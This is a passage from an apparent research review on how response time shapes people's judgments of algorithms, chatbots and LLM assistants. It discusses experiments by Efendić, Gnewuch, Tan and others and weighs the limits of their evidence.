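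Their results support this only in part. They had expected difficulty to matter and the source not to, but the source still mattered. Across easy and difficult cases together, slowness helped the human colleague in both versions and had no significant effect on the algorithm in either. About 50 people judged each kind of adviser, too few to show reliably whether difficulty worked the same way for both. A lack of information is also an unusual kind of difficulty, because an algorithm with only one fact to work with has less to calculate and so has no obvious reason to take longer.

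A supplementary experiment, Study 8, contradicts the main finding more directly. Efendić and colleagues described the advisers as either average or expert. Participants rated average advisers' slow predictions as more accurate than their fast ones, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Speed had no effect on ratings of experts, possibly because those ratings were already near the top of the scale. Perhaps people can imagine an "average" algorithm struggling, so a little more time seems well spent. The result for average algorithms is the opposite of the one in the paper's title, which suggests that a small change in how an algorithm is described can alter whether slowness counts against it.

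### What people do with a slow prediction

Study 6 tested whether the preference for fast algorithms extends from ratings to what people say they would do. Two hundred people read StatCast's sales forecasts and said how likely they were to disregard each one and consult a colleague instead. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.90 for slow forecasts and 3.48 for fast ones. Both are below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards keeping the algorithm's forecast even after a delay.

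A separate group of 50 people answered the same question without learning how long StatCast had taken. Their average was 3.54, about the same as for fast forecasts. Efendić and colleagues infer that people penalise a slow algorithm rather than reward a fast one. This would make sense if people assume an algorithm is fast unless told otherwise, although a group of 50 is too small to be conclusive.

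In Study 7, Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people, half in Britain and half in the United States, 12 real predictions for upcoming matches in the Championship, the second tier of English football. The predictions came from an algorithm on the statistics website FiveThirtyEight. Each appeared with a time in seconds, randomly chosen to be either fast (between about 1 and 3 seconds) or slow (between about 11 and 13). Participants rated the predictions, then saw the whole list again with the same times and picked three. They earned five pence for each pick that came true.

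Participants chose the fast prediction in 381 of 600 picks (63.5%), compared with the 300 or so expected if speed had made no difference. They also rated the fast predictions higher, by 4.84 to 4.05, a wider gap than in Study 3. The times were random, so favouring fast predictions gained them nothing. The statistical test treated the 600 picks as independent, though each person made three. But the result would be very unlikely to arise by chance even if everyone's three picks had been identical.

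The effect was stronger among Americans, who picked fast predictions 67.6% of the time, than among the British, who picked them 59.3% of the time. The Americans also knew less about the league. As with the blurred pictures of armour, people relied more on how long the work took when they had less other information, though here they favoured the faster work instead of the slower.

Two features of the study make the figure of 63.5% hard to apply elsewhere. Participants could win at most 15 pence, and they chose from a list that showed the times side by side, so they could use speed to choose between matches they knew nothing about. Someone who receives a single forecast can't choose a faster one. Efendić and colleagues had also planned to exclude anyone who averaged more than ten seconds per prediction, in case they were looking up the teams, but dropped the rule after finding that it would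 remove 98 of the 200 participants.

### Experiments in which a slow algorithm did better

Other researchers found benefits from a slow algorithm. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that a good response time depends on the purpose. A word processor should respond quickly, but it might be better for an algorithm that advises on whether to consider someone for parole to respond slowly.

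*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports a series of experiments, some online and some in person. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm, and the researchers varied how good the advice was and how long it took to arrive. Each participant experienced only one speed. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less.

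The effort heuristic does not easily explain this. If people had taken the delay as a sign of hard work, they should have followed the slow algorithm's advice more, or less if they had taken it as a sign of a fault, whether the advice was good or bad. Instead, they became better at telling good advice from bad, which suggests that the delay changed how they thought about the task and not just what they thought of the algorithm. In interviews, participants told Park that they had often used the wait to compare how they and the algorithm were arriving at their estimates.

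*The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) also found an advantage for slowness. In a laboratory, 116 students did tasks for pay with advice from an AI that responded either quickly or slowly. When the AI took longer, the students showed less algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform better than people. This held both for tasks that called for fast, intuitive thinking and for tasks that called for slow, deliberate thinking.

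This counts against an explanation based on difficulty if tasks that require deliberate thought also seem harder for the machine. Slowness should then have helped more with those tasks, or only with those. But how hard a task seems for a machine can differ from how hard it is for a person. A long multiplication makes a student think slowly but is trivial for a computer. The same student recognises a face without thinking, and may still suppose that this is hard for a computer.

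### Effort in creative work

In research on creative work, the audience usually doesn't know how long a piece took to make, so they infer the effort from its label. *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a 2026 paper on short online videos and similar content, calls this inference perceived effort, meaning a viewer's own estimate of the time, energy and thought that went into making something, whatever its actual quality. Viewers who scroll quickly have little else to base that estimate on, the paper points out, so a label can strongly affect it.

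People tend to assume that less effort went into something labelled as made by AI. Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025), in *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, connect this to the stereotype of machines. People perceive products and services differently when a label says that AI created them, even if they are identical to ones that people made, partly because they tend to credit AI with less effort and less creativity. The machine heuristic and the effort heuristic would then work together, since people would assume that a machine produces things easily and value those things less as a result.

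A forecaster's customers may want the algorithm to be quick, but a painting made in no time may seem to have taken no effort and to mean little. The review of AI-generated art raises the possibility that viewers assume by default that AI works quickly, and that telling them about the time and effort involved would reduce their aversion to the result. If it did, slowness would count in an algorithm's favour, as it does for Kruger's painter.

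People do not always credit AI with less effort, however. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants read sympathetic replies from humans and from an AI, and thought the AI's replies showed more effort. Those who saw more effort in the AI's replies, relative to the human ones, also rated the AI's replies as better and chose them more often, whereas perceived effort had not gone together with quality for StatCast. The analysis was exploratory, and participants rated effort only after reading a whole block of replies, so those who found a reply comforting may have concluded afterwards that a lot of effort had gone into it.

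### Which differences between the tasks could matter

Both interpretations of a delay also appear in research on generative AI. *Worth the Wait* (2026) describes one account in which speed signals competence and another in which taking time signals deliberation and care. At least three differences between the experiments on older algorithms could explain why slowness hurt in some and helped in others.

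The explanation with the most direct support is that people's reaction to a slow algorithm depends on how hard they think the task is for a machine. Predicting sales means combining numbers, and about four in five people in Study 3 thought this was easy for an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues give image recognition as an example of the reverse, a task that is very easy for people but was then difficult for algorithms, and their account predicts that slowness would help an algorithm there. Park's participants did a visual recognition task. People also seem not to expect sympathetic replies or works of art to be easy for a machine. If this explanation is right, the shop chatbot from the earlier example should lose a little trust by pausing over a delivery date, and might gain some by pausing over a disputed refund. But the explanation predicts more trust in a slow algorithm whether its advice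 is good or bad, and Park's participants followed the bad algorithm less when it was slow.

That result fits better with a difference in the participants' tasks. In Park's experiments, participants worked on the same problem as the algorithm, and a delay gave them time to form their own view before they saw its answer. In the StatCast studies, the delay was only a phrase or a number on the screen, so it gave participants no extra time to think. They also could not check a forecast for an imaginary product, and a delay can only help people tell good advice from bad if they have some way of judging the advice.

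The experiments also differed in whether people could compare speeds. In most of the StatCast studies, each participant saw both fast and slow predictions, which drew attention to speed and provided a standard to judge it by. Park's participants saw only one speed and may not have known whether it was slow for that kind of algorithm. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each person saw in the mixed-speed studies, slowness still improved ratings of a human but made no difference to ratings of an algorithm. Most people have a lifetime of experience with how long other people take to think, but in 2020 few had much idea how long a forecasting algorithm should take. In Study 5, where each participant saw only one speed, the penalty for a slow algorithm grew as people saw more of its predictions.

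## How prior use changes the response time people expect

Gambino and colleagues propose that people form separate scripts for talking devices. If so, the response time people expect should depend on how much they have used such devices. Newcomers would expect a chatbot to take about as long as a person, and regular users would expect it to take as long as the chatbots they know. This expectation would change over many encounters in which devices don't match the human script.

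The evidence Gambino and colleagues collected concerns other kinds of behaviour. In one study they cite, children's social responses to robots declined over time. In another, people's previous experience with computers affected how socially they treated a computer. They also note that such experience has spread fast, with the share of American adults who have a smartphone rising from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019. But Gambino and colleagues did not test their proposal, and Lew and Walther (2023) point out in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations* that it included no example of how to distinguish the two scripts in a study.

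The customer service chatbots of the 2010s could answer in a fraction of a second, which a person cannot do. A short delay should therefore feel natural to newcomers and odd to regular users.

### The phone-plan experiment

*Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction. Designers and researchers had disagreed about delays. Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied too quickly, while a software company warned that nobody would use a chatbot unless it was fast. Gnewuch's team had earlier found that delays made a chatbot seem more human and left users more satisfied, but another group found that delays made a chatbot less likeable. Gnewuch and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because users differed in experience.

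In the experiment, 202 students at a laboratory in Karlsruhe each received a made-up phone bill. The bill showed that the student was on the wrong plan, for example because they used far more data than the plan included. The student then asked a chatbot for a better plan, knowing that it was a chatbot. The chatbot asked about their usage and recommended a plan, and the exchange took about five minutes.

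The chatbot followed the same dialogue for everyone and differed only in speed. It replied to 67 students in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, as fast as the connection allowed, and waited 2.3 seconds on average before replying to the other 135. Some of these 135 students had a fixed delay and others a varying one, but both groups reacted similarly, so the researchers combined them.

Afterwards the students rated the chatbot's social presence and their intention to use it on seven-point scales. They also reported how often they used chatbots, from "never" to "daily". Gnewuch and colleagues counted those who had never used one as novices (46% of the sample) and everyone else as experienced. They did not measure the machine heuristic, so the experiment concerns only response time.

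| Average social presence (1–7) | Instant reply | Delayed reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3.12 | 3.80 | +0.68 |
| Experienced users | 4.25 | 3.74 | −0.51 |

The delay made the chatbot seem more sociable to novices and less sociable to experienced users. These effects cancelled out across all 202 students, with averages of 3.71 for instant replies and 3.76 for delayed ones, so a researcher who ignored experience would have concluded that the delay had no effect.

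The main analysis also adjusted for age, gender and how sociable the students were. Leaving out those adjustments, it has the same form as the equation for testing the machine heuristic, with delay in place of the label and experience in place of belief:

social presence = a + (0.69 × delay) + (1.13 × experience) − (1.20 × delay × experience)

Delay is 0 for an instant reply and 1 for a delayed one, and experience is 0 for a novice and 1 for an experienced user. The last term is therefore zero for novices, so a delay raises social presence by 0.69 points. For experienced users, a delay changes it by 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51 points. These effects are moderate, about half and two-fifths of a standard deviation, but both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.14 to 1.23 for novices and −1.02 to −0.01 for experienced users, and the interval for experienced users barely excludes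 no effect.

### From social presence to intention to use

Gnewuch and colleagues then asked whether social presence carried the effect of the delay through to students' willingness to use the chatbot. As in the analysis of effort and forecasts, the effect through a mediator is the product of two steps. Each extra point of social presence went with 0.66 more points of intention to use among novices, but only 0.30 more among experienced users. The indirect effects are therefore:

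- novices: 0.69 × 0.66 ≈ 0.45
- experienced users: −0.51 × 0.30 ≈ −0.15

Social presence mattered more to novices, as Gnewuch and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that people who have never used a chatbot expect something close to human conversation and feel let down without it, whereas experienced users know a chatbot's limits and judge it by its usefulness. Novices' intentions to use the chatbot were reliably lower than experienced users' only when social presence was low, at 2.74 or less.

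The students' intentions differed little between instant and delayed replies, however. Novices averaged 4.20 with instant replies and 4.34 with delayed ones, while experienced users averaged 4.66 and 4.58. An indirect effect is only the part of the delay's influence that passes through the mediator, and other influences can offset it. The estimated direct effect, which is the remaining part, was −0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.34.

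Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment gives reasonable evidence that a delay changes how sociable a chatbot seems, but little evidence that it changes whether people would use one. They controlled the delay but not how sociable each student found the chatbot, and the students rated social presence and their intention to use it in the same questionnaire. A student who was pleased with the recommended plan might have rated both highly.

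### Did the delay break an expectation?

Gnewuch and colleagues explain the reversal with expectancy violations theory. Novices expect a human pace, so an instant reply surprises them and draws their attention to the chatbot. They start to think deliberately about what it is, which interrupts their automatic habit of treating it as a social partner. Experienced users expect an instant reply, so a delay sets off the same process.

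In Gnewuch and colleagues' account, surprise lowers social presence by making people think, even if they like what surprised them. This differs slightly from Burgoon's theory, in which it matters whether the surprise is welcome. Under Burgoon's theory, an instant reply could be a positive violation for a novice, since most customers would presumably be glad of a faster answer.

The data also don't support two of the account's predictions. Experienced users and novices gave the delayed chatbot almost the same ratings for social presence, although the account predicts lower ratings from experienced users because only they are surprised by the delay. The two groups differed only over the instant chatbot, by 1.13 points. Novices with a delayed chatbot averaged 3.80 and experienced users with an instant one averaged 4.25, although the account predicts similar levels of social presence because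 the chatbot had supposedly met both groups' expectations.

The theory can explain this pattern if experienced users find chatbots more sociable in general, perhaps because people who enjoy talking to chatbots keep using them. The delay would then have brought experienced users down to the novices' level instead of below it. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption, and Gnewuch and colleagues had argued that experienced users expect little social presence from a chatbot.

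It is also unclear how noticeable the violation was. On a scale from 1 (slow) to 7 (fast), students rated the instant chatbot 6.67 and the delayed one 5.81, so they noticed the difference but still thought of the delayed chatbot as fast. Gnewuch and colleagues did not ask how students interpreted the pause. Some may have thought the program was working out an answer, others may have thought the connection was poor, and a few may have suspected a trick to make the chatbot seem human.

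The largest gap is that nobody measured the expectations directly. Gnewuch and colleagues did not ask students how fast a reply should be, because the question would have made them pay attention to speed. They inferred the expectations from the fact that most chatbots of the time answered at once, but some experienced users may have dealt with slow ones.

### What people say they expect

Lew and Walther avoided this problem by questioning a separate group of people. They asked 97 Americans to imagine an online chat with a salesperson on a shopping site, and one with a chatbot. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they expected each to do things such as "respond quickly" and "give a prompt reply". The average was 5.63 for the chatbot and 5.17 for the salesperson.

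This comes closer to measuring a stereotype that machines are fast than the machine heuristic scales do. Participants expected chatbots to be quicker than human staff, but by less than half a point, and they expected the staff to be quick too. The ratings do not measure how many seconds people had in mind. Lew and Walther did not compare people with different amounts of experience, so the result does not show that the expectation comes from using chatbots. Participants could have picked it up from advertising or from a general idea that computers are fast.

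Lew and Walther then tested whether breaking the expectation mattered. Another 258 people watched a simulated chat between a customer and a shoe shop's representative, presented as either an employee or a chatbot. The representative replied after 8 or 40 seconds, and either did or did not take account of what the customer had already said. Since people expect chatbots to be faster, a slow chatbot should have lost more credibility than an equally slow employee.

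When the replies took account of the customer's earlier messages, competence ratings fell from 5.13 with fast replies to 3.92 with slow ones, and the fall did not depend on whether the representative was an employee or a chatbot. When the replies were less attentive, speed made no reliable difference to the ratings of either. A small difference in what people expect may be too weak to change how they react, at least when they are watching someone else wait. Lew and Walther also took both speeds from research on human conversation, so participants may have found even the faster speed, 8 seconds, slow for a chatbot. In that case, neither speed met their expectations of a chatbot.

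### What counts as experience

The phone-plan experiment randomly assigned students to a fast or slow chatbot, so comparing the two speeds among novices, or among experienced users, is a fair test of the delay's effect. But the students had chosen whether to use chatbots before the experiment. Experienced users may have been more interested in technology, more impatient or more often in need of customer service, and any of these could have changed how they reacted to a delay. Gnewuch and colleagues found no difference in experience between the students who got fast and slow replies, but this doesn't show that novices and experienced users were alike in other ways.

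The measure of experience was also crude. Anyone who had ever used a chatbot counted as experienced, so the group could include both students who had used one once and students who used them every day. If use gradually changes what people expect, daily users should react more strongly to a delay than occasional ones. The questionnaire recorded how often students used chatbots, but the answers were unevenly spread across the five options, and Gnewuch and colleagues merged all the users into one group. They recommend that later studies look at different levels of experience.

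Chatbots have also changed since Gnewuch and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Their chatbot worked out what a student wanted and followed a prepared dialogue, and the systems their experienced users knew probably did much the same. People who use language models are used to different response times. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Nov, 2026) reports an experiment in which people found an LLM assistant's answers less thoughtful and less useful after a wait of 2 seconds than after 9 to 20 seconds. Yet most participants in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) said they would use the fastest system they had tried, and they rejected the slowest. The principle that people expect what they are used to could still hold, but the finding that experienced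 users dislike a two-second pause may apply only to chatbots like those of 2020.

Familiarity with the subject is different from experience with the machine. Gnewuch and colleagues support their argument with an experiment by Tsekouras and others, in which people who knew more about a product, such as cars, responded less positively when a website took longer to make recommendations. Efendić and colleagues found the opposite with football. Little can be inferred from either result about the effect of experience with the machine.

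### Twelve predictions from one algorithm

Efendić and colleagues came closer to controlling experience in their Study 5 by deciding what every participant saw. They showed 236 people 12 football predictions and again named StatCast as the source. They randomly assigned participants to read either that every prediction had come quickly (for example, "instantly") or that every one had come slowly (for example, "after a lengthy period"). Participants rated how accurate and how persuasive each prediction was, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

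| Average rating (1–7) | Fast algorithm | Slow algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 4.77 | 4.33 | 0.44 |
| Twelfth prediction | 4.74 | 3.96 | 0.78 |

The gap between ratings of the fast and slow algorithms nearly doubled, because ratings of the slow one fell by 0.37 points while those of the fast one hardly changed. Participants were randomly assigned to a speed, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain this.

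Efendić and colleagues conclude that experience with an algorithm makes people more sensitive to its speed, because at first they have no standard to judge it by. But participants already rated the slow algorithm lower on the first prediction, before they had any experience with StatCast. Those who read only about slow predictions also had no fast ones to compare them with, so it is unclear how they would have acquired a standard.

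The result also doesn't fit the idea that people come to expect what they are used to. If participants gave low ratings because StatCast was slower than they expected, the gap should have shrunk by the twelfth prediction, as they learned that it was slow. Perhaps they kept comparing it with their idea of computers in general, and each further delay made a fault seem more likely. They may also have grown tired of reading about delays.

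Prior experience may therefore affect people differently from experience gained during an exchange. A customer who has used many fast chatbots arrives at the shop's website expecting a fast reply. If the chatbot there is slow, they may think less of it with every message, even once they know it will be slow.

Study 5 is limited evidence for this. It was the only one of the seven studies that Efendić and colleagues did not preregister. They tested the gap at the first and last predictions, but report no test of whether its growth could have been due to chance. The study had no human forecaster for comparison, so people might grow just as tired of a slow human forecaster. Participants also only read about the delays, and making 12 predictions gave them only a few minutes of experience.

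### Why age is not experience

Older people are often newer to chatbots than students are, so comparing age groups might offer another test. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* (Wang and Lo, 2025) compared 77 people aged 18 to 23 with 83 people aged 56 to 81, all in Taiwan. For five days, participants chatted for about 15 to 20 minutes a day with a companion chatbot in the messaging app LINE. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-3, and four characters with different personalities answered every message. Some participants got replies almost at once (the paper gives 0.1 seconds in one place and about 3 seconds in another). The others waited a random time between 10 and 60 seconds.

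| Average rating (1–7) | Younger, instant | Younger, delayed | Older, instant | Older, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.11 | 3.29 | 3.89 | 4.20 |
| Intention to use | 4.33 | 3.43 | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Social presence | 4.06 | 3.83 | 4.46 | 4.65 |

Younger adults were clearly less satisfied when the chatbot delayed its responses, while older adults were slightly more satisfied, and this difference between the age groups was statistically significant. The difference was only marginal for intention to use the chatbot (p = 0.075), and there was no reliable difference for social presence. The safer conclusion is that older adults minded long waits less than younger adults did. Wang and Lo's conclusion that older adults prefer delayed responses is stronger than their figures allow, since older adults' satisfaction rose by only 0.31 points and their intention to use the chatbot fell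 very slightly.

The pattern only superficially resembles the one in the phone-plan experiment, with older adults in place of novices. In that experiment, experience affected social presence, on which the age groups did not reliably differ. The delays were also several times longer than the phone-plan experiment's 2.3 seconds. A 2.3-second pause seems like the time a person might need to type, but a user who waits a minute for a reply may have put the phone down.

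More importantly, Wang and Lo report no measure of earlier chatbot use, and an older person may have used chatbots more than a younger one. The groups also differed in ways other than familiarity with technology. About nine in ten of the older participants had retired, while none of the younger ones had, and the older group's education ranged from primary school to postgraduate degrees. Wang and Lo attribute the result to age rather than experience. They suggest that older people process information more slowly, so a pause gives them time to take in the last message, and that they care more about emotionally meaningful conversation than about speed.

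If this is right, older people should keep the preference however much they use chatbots, whereas it should fade with use if the reason is inexperience. A researcher could test which explanation is right by recruiting novices and regular users in both age groups. The participants in Taiwan had all used this chatbot for five days before they filled in the questionnaire, so none was a newcomer in the way the phone-plan novices were.

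### Following the same people

Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a human-like delay could disappear or reverse as users gain experience. Their evidence compares different people at one point in time, so it doesn't establish that experience changes a person's expectations. If people who like quick answers were more likely to take up chatbots than patient people, experienced users would expect faster replies than novices even if using a chatbot changed nobody's expectations.

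Researchers have to question the same people before and after use to find out whether it changes their expectations. Gambino and colleagues called for such studies in 2020 because their theory treats time as essential to how new scripts form. Several now exist, but they focus on subjects other than response time. Said (2026) surveyed 27 users of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, over four weeks and found that they adjusted their expectations during that time, but the survey was about trust. *Expectation and Its Change Over Time* asked 28 learners at an early and a later stage what they expected of a course chatbot, focusing on its academic value.

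Research on robots has addressed speed more directly. Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How Quickly Should a Communication Robot Respond?*, found that people liked a talking robot best when it took one second to respond, then examined whether this preference lasted as people got used to the robot. However, people may not expect the wait they prefer, since someone can want an answer in one second and be quite sure that it will take ten.

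No published study appears to have followed the same users for months and measured how long they expected an AI system to take. Such a study would have to ask users how many seconds they expect a particular task to take, since they may expect a chatbot to look up a delivery date faster than it writes an essay. It would also have to record how long each person actually waited. Ideally, the researchers would give some newcomers a fast system and others a slow one, then test whether the two groups came to expect different speeds from a chatbot that neither had used before.

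When a study follows people over time, users who dislike a system tend to give it up, so those who remain after six months may look more tolerant of delays than the original group, even if nobody has become more tolerant. The systems also change during the study. If a provider makes its chatbot faster, every participant may come to expect faster replies, including those who hardly used it. Recruiting a new group of first-time users at each stage would help researchers separate the effect of a person's own use from a change in what everyone expects.

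## How users of language models interpret a wait

In the phone-plan experiment, a reply that took 2.3 seconds counted as slow. People who use large language models often wait longer than that, and many can choose between a fast model and one that spends more time on its answer. Researchers who have studied these waits measured response time and people's reactions, but not the machine heuristic. Their results show how people interpret a delay. They don't show whether that interpretation comes from a stereotype of machines.

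### Why a language model takes time to answer

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most chatbots stream the answer, showing the text as the model writes it. The user therefore waits first for the answer to begin and then for it to finish. Time to first token is the interval between sending a message and seeing the first token of the reply, so it is the response time of a language model. The whole wait is:

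time to complete answer = time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ tokens per second)

At 25 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 12 seconds to write. If the first token appears after 2 seconds, the user has the full answer after 14 seconds.

Reasoning models take longer to begin because they work through the problem before they answer. A model that searches the web has to wait for the results, and a busy server can delay any model. Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can take far longer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent working in the background might return its results minutes or hours later.

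*Worth the Wait* gives timings for complete answers on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and compare the replies. Between February 2025 and May 2026, the median answer took 20 seconds from the request to the last word, and the middle half took between 9 and 39 seconds. In the slowest tenth of conversations, relative to the amount of text, the median wait was 111 seconds.

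These are very long waits by older standards. Usability research from the 1960s onwards settled on three rough thresholds: a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within 1 second preserves the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. Researchers developed these thresholds for tasks with predictable results, such as opening a file. Someone who asks a language model for advice can't know what it will write, and the exchange resembles a conversation, in which people read meaning into pauses. Streaming also gives people something to read long before the answer is complete.

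### Two, nine and twenty seconds

Tan and colleagues tested whether the time to first token changes how people use a language model and what they think of its answers. They recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month, and randomly assigned them to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply to begin. They chose 2 seconds because language models rarely start within one second, 9 because it is just under the old 10-second threshold, and 20 because a reasoning model can take that long.

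Participants did three tasks with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half did creation tasks: writing a slogan, thinking of ways to keep distracted students working, and filling a gap in an article. The others did advice tasks, such as helping a colleague who struggled to focus at home, or finding what was missing from a comparison of two job offers. They could all send as many prompts as they liked. During each wait, a pulsing cursor appeared with no message about "thinking", and the text then streamed at 25 tokens per second for everyone.

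Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's answers on seven qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after waits of 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Ratings after the two longer waits were reliably higher than after the shortest, by about a third of a standard deviation, but did not differ reliably from each other. Ratings for usefulness were higher after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). According to the paper's abstract, answers were also seen as less useful after 2 seconds than after 20, but that difference was not statistically significant.

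Response time had no reliable effect on the other five ratings, which included trust in the information and whether the quality of the answers met expectations. The usefulness result (p = 0.028) is fairly weak evidence, because a researcher who tests seven ratings has a good chance of finding one result like that by luck. The thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) is stronger. All the groups gave high ratings, so the people who waited 2 seconds still thought the answers were thoughtful.

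Participants sent about as many prompts whether they waited 2 seconds or 20, and they did not find the work more demanding or frustrating when the wait was longer. The type of task had a larger effect on the number of prompts, which averaged 6.2 for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

When asked, about 27% of participants in the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% in the 9-second group and 81% in the 20-second group. Nearly a fifth of the people who had repeatedly waited 20 seconds therefore reported no delay. Some may have forgotten it, and others may not have thought of the pause as a delay.

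The 140 people who noticed a delay then described how it had affected them. About 45% said it had made little or no difference, and about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a bad connection, and 7% found the wait frustrating or disruptive. Tan and colleagues favour deliberation as the explanation for the higher ratings, but only 43 of the 240 participants mentioned it. People who hadn't noticed a delay were not asked, so the true figure could be higher.

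### Did everyone see the same answers?

All groups used the same model, GPT-4o. It wrote each reply live in response to what the participant had typed, so people saw different answers even when they were doing the same task. WSN, New York University's student newspaper, was therefore wrong about the output when it reported that participants preferred slower responses "despite identical output across conditions".

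Random assignment should prevent this from favouring any group, as long as the delay does not change what people type. The delay did change what a few participants typed. Twelve described changing how they used the assistant, seven of them in the 20-second group. One of the seven put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid sending another. A fuller prompt can produce a better answer, so some of the higher ratings after long waits may reflect better answers. Because so few people reported this, it probably explains only a small part of the difference.

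The exclusions are a greater concern. Tan and colleagues removed 63 of 309 people because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. The limit was therefore 2.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 24 seconds in the 20-second group. An extra half-second from a slow connection would remove someone from the first group but not from the second. The final groups were almost equal in size, but their members may have differed in their connections or the length of their conversations.

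*Worth the Wait* compares fast and slow delivery of identical text. From March 2026, compar:IA saved money by sometimes reusing a model's earlier answer to the same question. The site decided at random whether to replay a stored answer or generate a new one. A replayed answer filled the screen in about 0.3 seconds, while a new one typically took 4.3 seconds and appeared as the model wrote it.

Visitors voted on 265 texts in two forms, either written out as they watched or shown all at once. The texts won 57% of the votes that chose a winner when written out and 29% when shown at once. Voters were also more likely to call a text superficial or incorrect when it was shown at once, although the words were the same.

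This shows that delivery can affect how people judge an answer's content, but it does not isolate the effect of the wait. A replayed answer arrived sooner and also appeared all at once, which may make it harder to follow than text shown at a readable pace. People may have inferred that less work went into it, or they may have skimmed it.

When visitors watched answers being written, slower answers were not detectably more likely to win. To separate the effect of speed from that of content, the researchers used days when a model's provider was busy, which slowed its answers for reasons unrelated to the question. They estimated that doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points.

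This does not contradict the experiment with GPT-4o. Busy servers lengthened the total time to the last word, whereas Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word. Votes on compar:IA are also a poor test of time to first token. The site shows neither answer until both models have started, so visitors can't easily see which model was slow to begin.

### Experiments and tasks in which people disliked waiting

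The virtual-agent experiment mentioned earlier, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), found that delays were harmful. Fifty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. A language model wrote the characters' replies, and a synthetic voice spoke them. The characters started to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The shortest delay was the minimum time the system needed to recognise speech, write a reply and turn it into sound.

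The researchers also varied what the characters did during the pause. Some stood in silence. Others had a rotating icon above their heads and a processing sound. The rest used a "natural" filler, touching their chin or the back of their head and saying something like "Hmm, let's see...". Each participant experienced every combination of delay and filler.

When the characters gave no sign during the pause, participants rated those that took 6.5 seconds to reply as less competent and less engaging than those that took 1.5 seconds. They also felt more awkward with the slow characters and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character from the fastest condition as their favourite, and 33 chose one from the slowest as their least favourite.

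The characters' ratings for competence and overall impression were reliably lower after a 6.5-second delay than after a 1.5-second one, but only engagement was reliably lower at 6.5 seconds than at 4. These results support a less exact claim than the researchers' conclusion that delays above 4 seconds spoil the experience. The experiment tested no delays between these lengths, so it can't locate a threshold.

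Natural fillers such as "hmm" made the 4-second and 6.5-second characters seem quicker to respond, but they did not reliably improve any other rating. The icon and sound did not reliably change any rating. Fillers may therefore make a character seem less slow without making it seem more competent.

People also complain about speed when waiting costs them money. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, asked 66 people, 44 of whom had help from an AI, to solve sliding-car puzzles. Each puzzle had a budget of $3, which fell by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the AI made. Participants kept their average remaining budget as a bonus. The AI took up to a second for each move, so ten moves could cost ten cents in time as well as fifty cents in fees.

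Several participants wanted the AI to move faster. Two called it "not fast enough" and "too slow", and a third wrote, "I expected the AI to be fast in its movements." Others praised it as efficient or swift. The third comment is close to the stereotype of an efficient machine, but Luo and colleagues did not measure the stereotype or vary the AI's speed. The AI was also a search algorithm that moved cars around a board, not a language model, and people could see each move as it happened. The comments show that some people expect speed from an AI, especially when they are paying for each second, but they do not show how common the expectation is.

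Outside experiments, long waits seem to make people ask fewer questions. In the compar:IA data, *Worth the Wait* reports that doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The paper reports a similar effect in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their transcripts. The median reply there took 6 seconds, and most of the drop came once replies were slower than the fastest tenth.

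Tan and colleagues may have found no such effect because their participants had to finish three tasks to be paid, whereas visitors to a free website can leave. But people who ask fewer questions are not necessarily dissatisfied, since some stop because they have their answer.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears once the response times are side by side.

| Study | System | Response times compared | Effect of a longer wait |
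|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Scripted text chatbot | 0.2–0.4 and 2.3 seconds | More sociable to novices, less sociable to experienced users |
| *Mitigating Response Delays* | Spoken characters in virtual reality | 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds | Less competent and less engaging at 6.5 seconds |
| Tan and colleagues | Text assistant running on GPT-4o | 2, 9 and 20 seconds | More thoughtful at 9 and 20 seconds |

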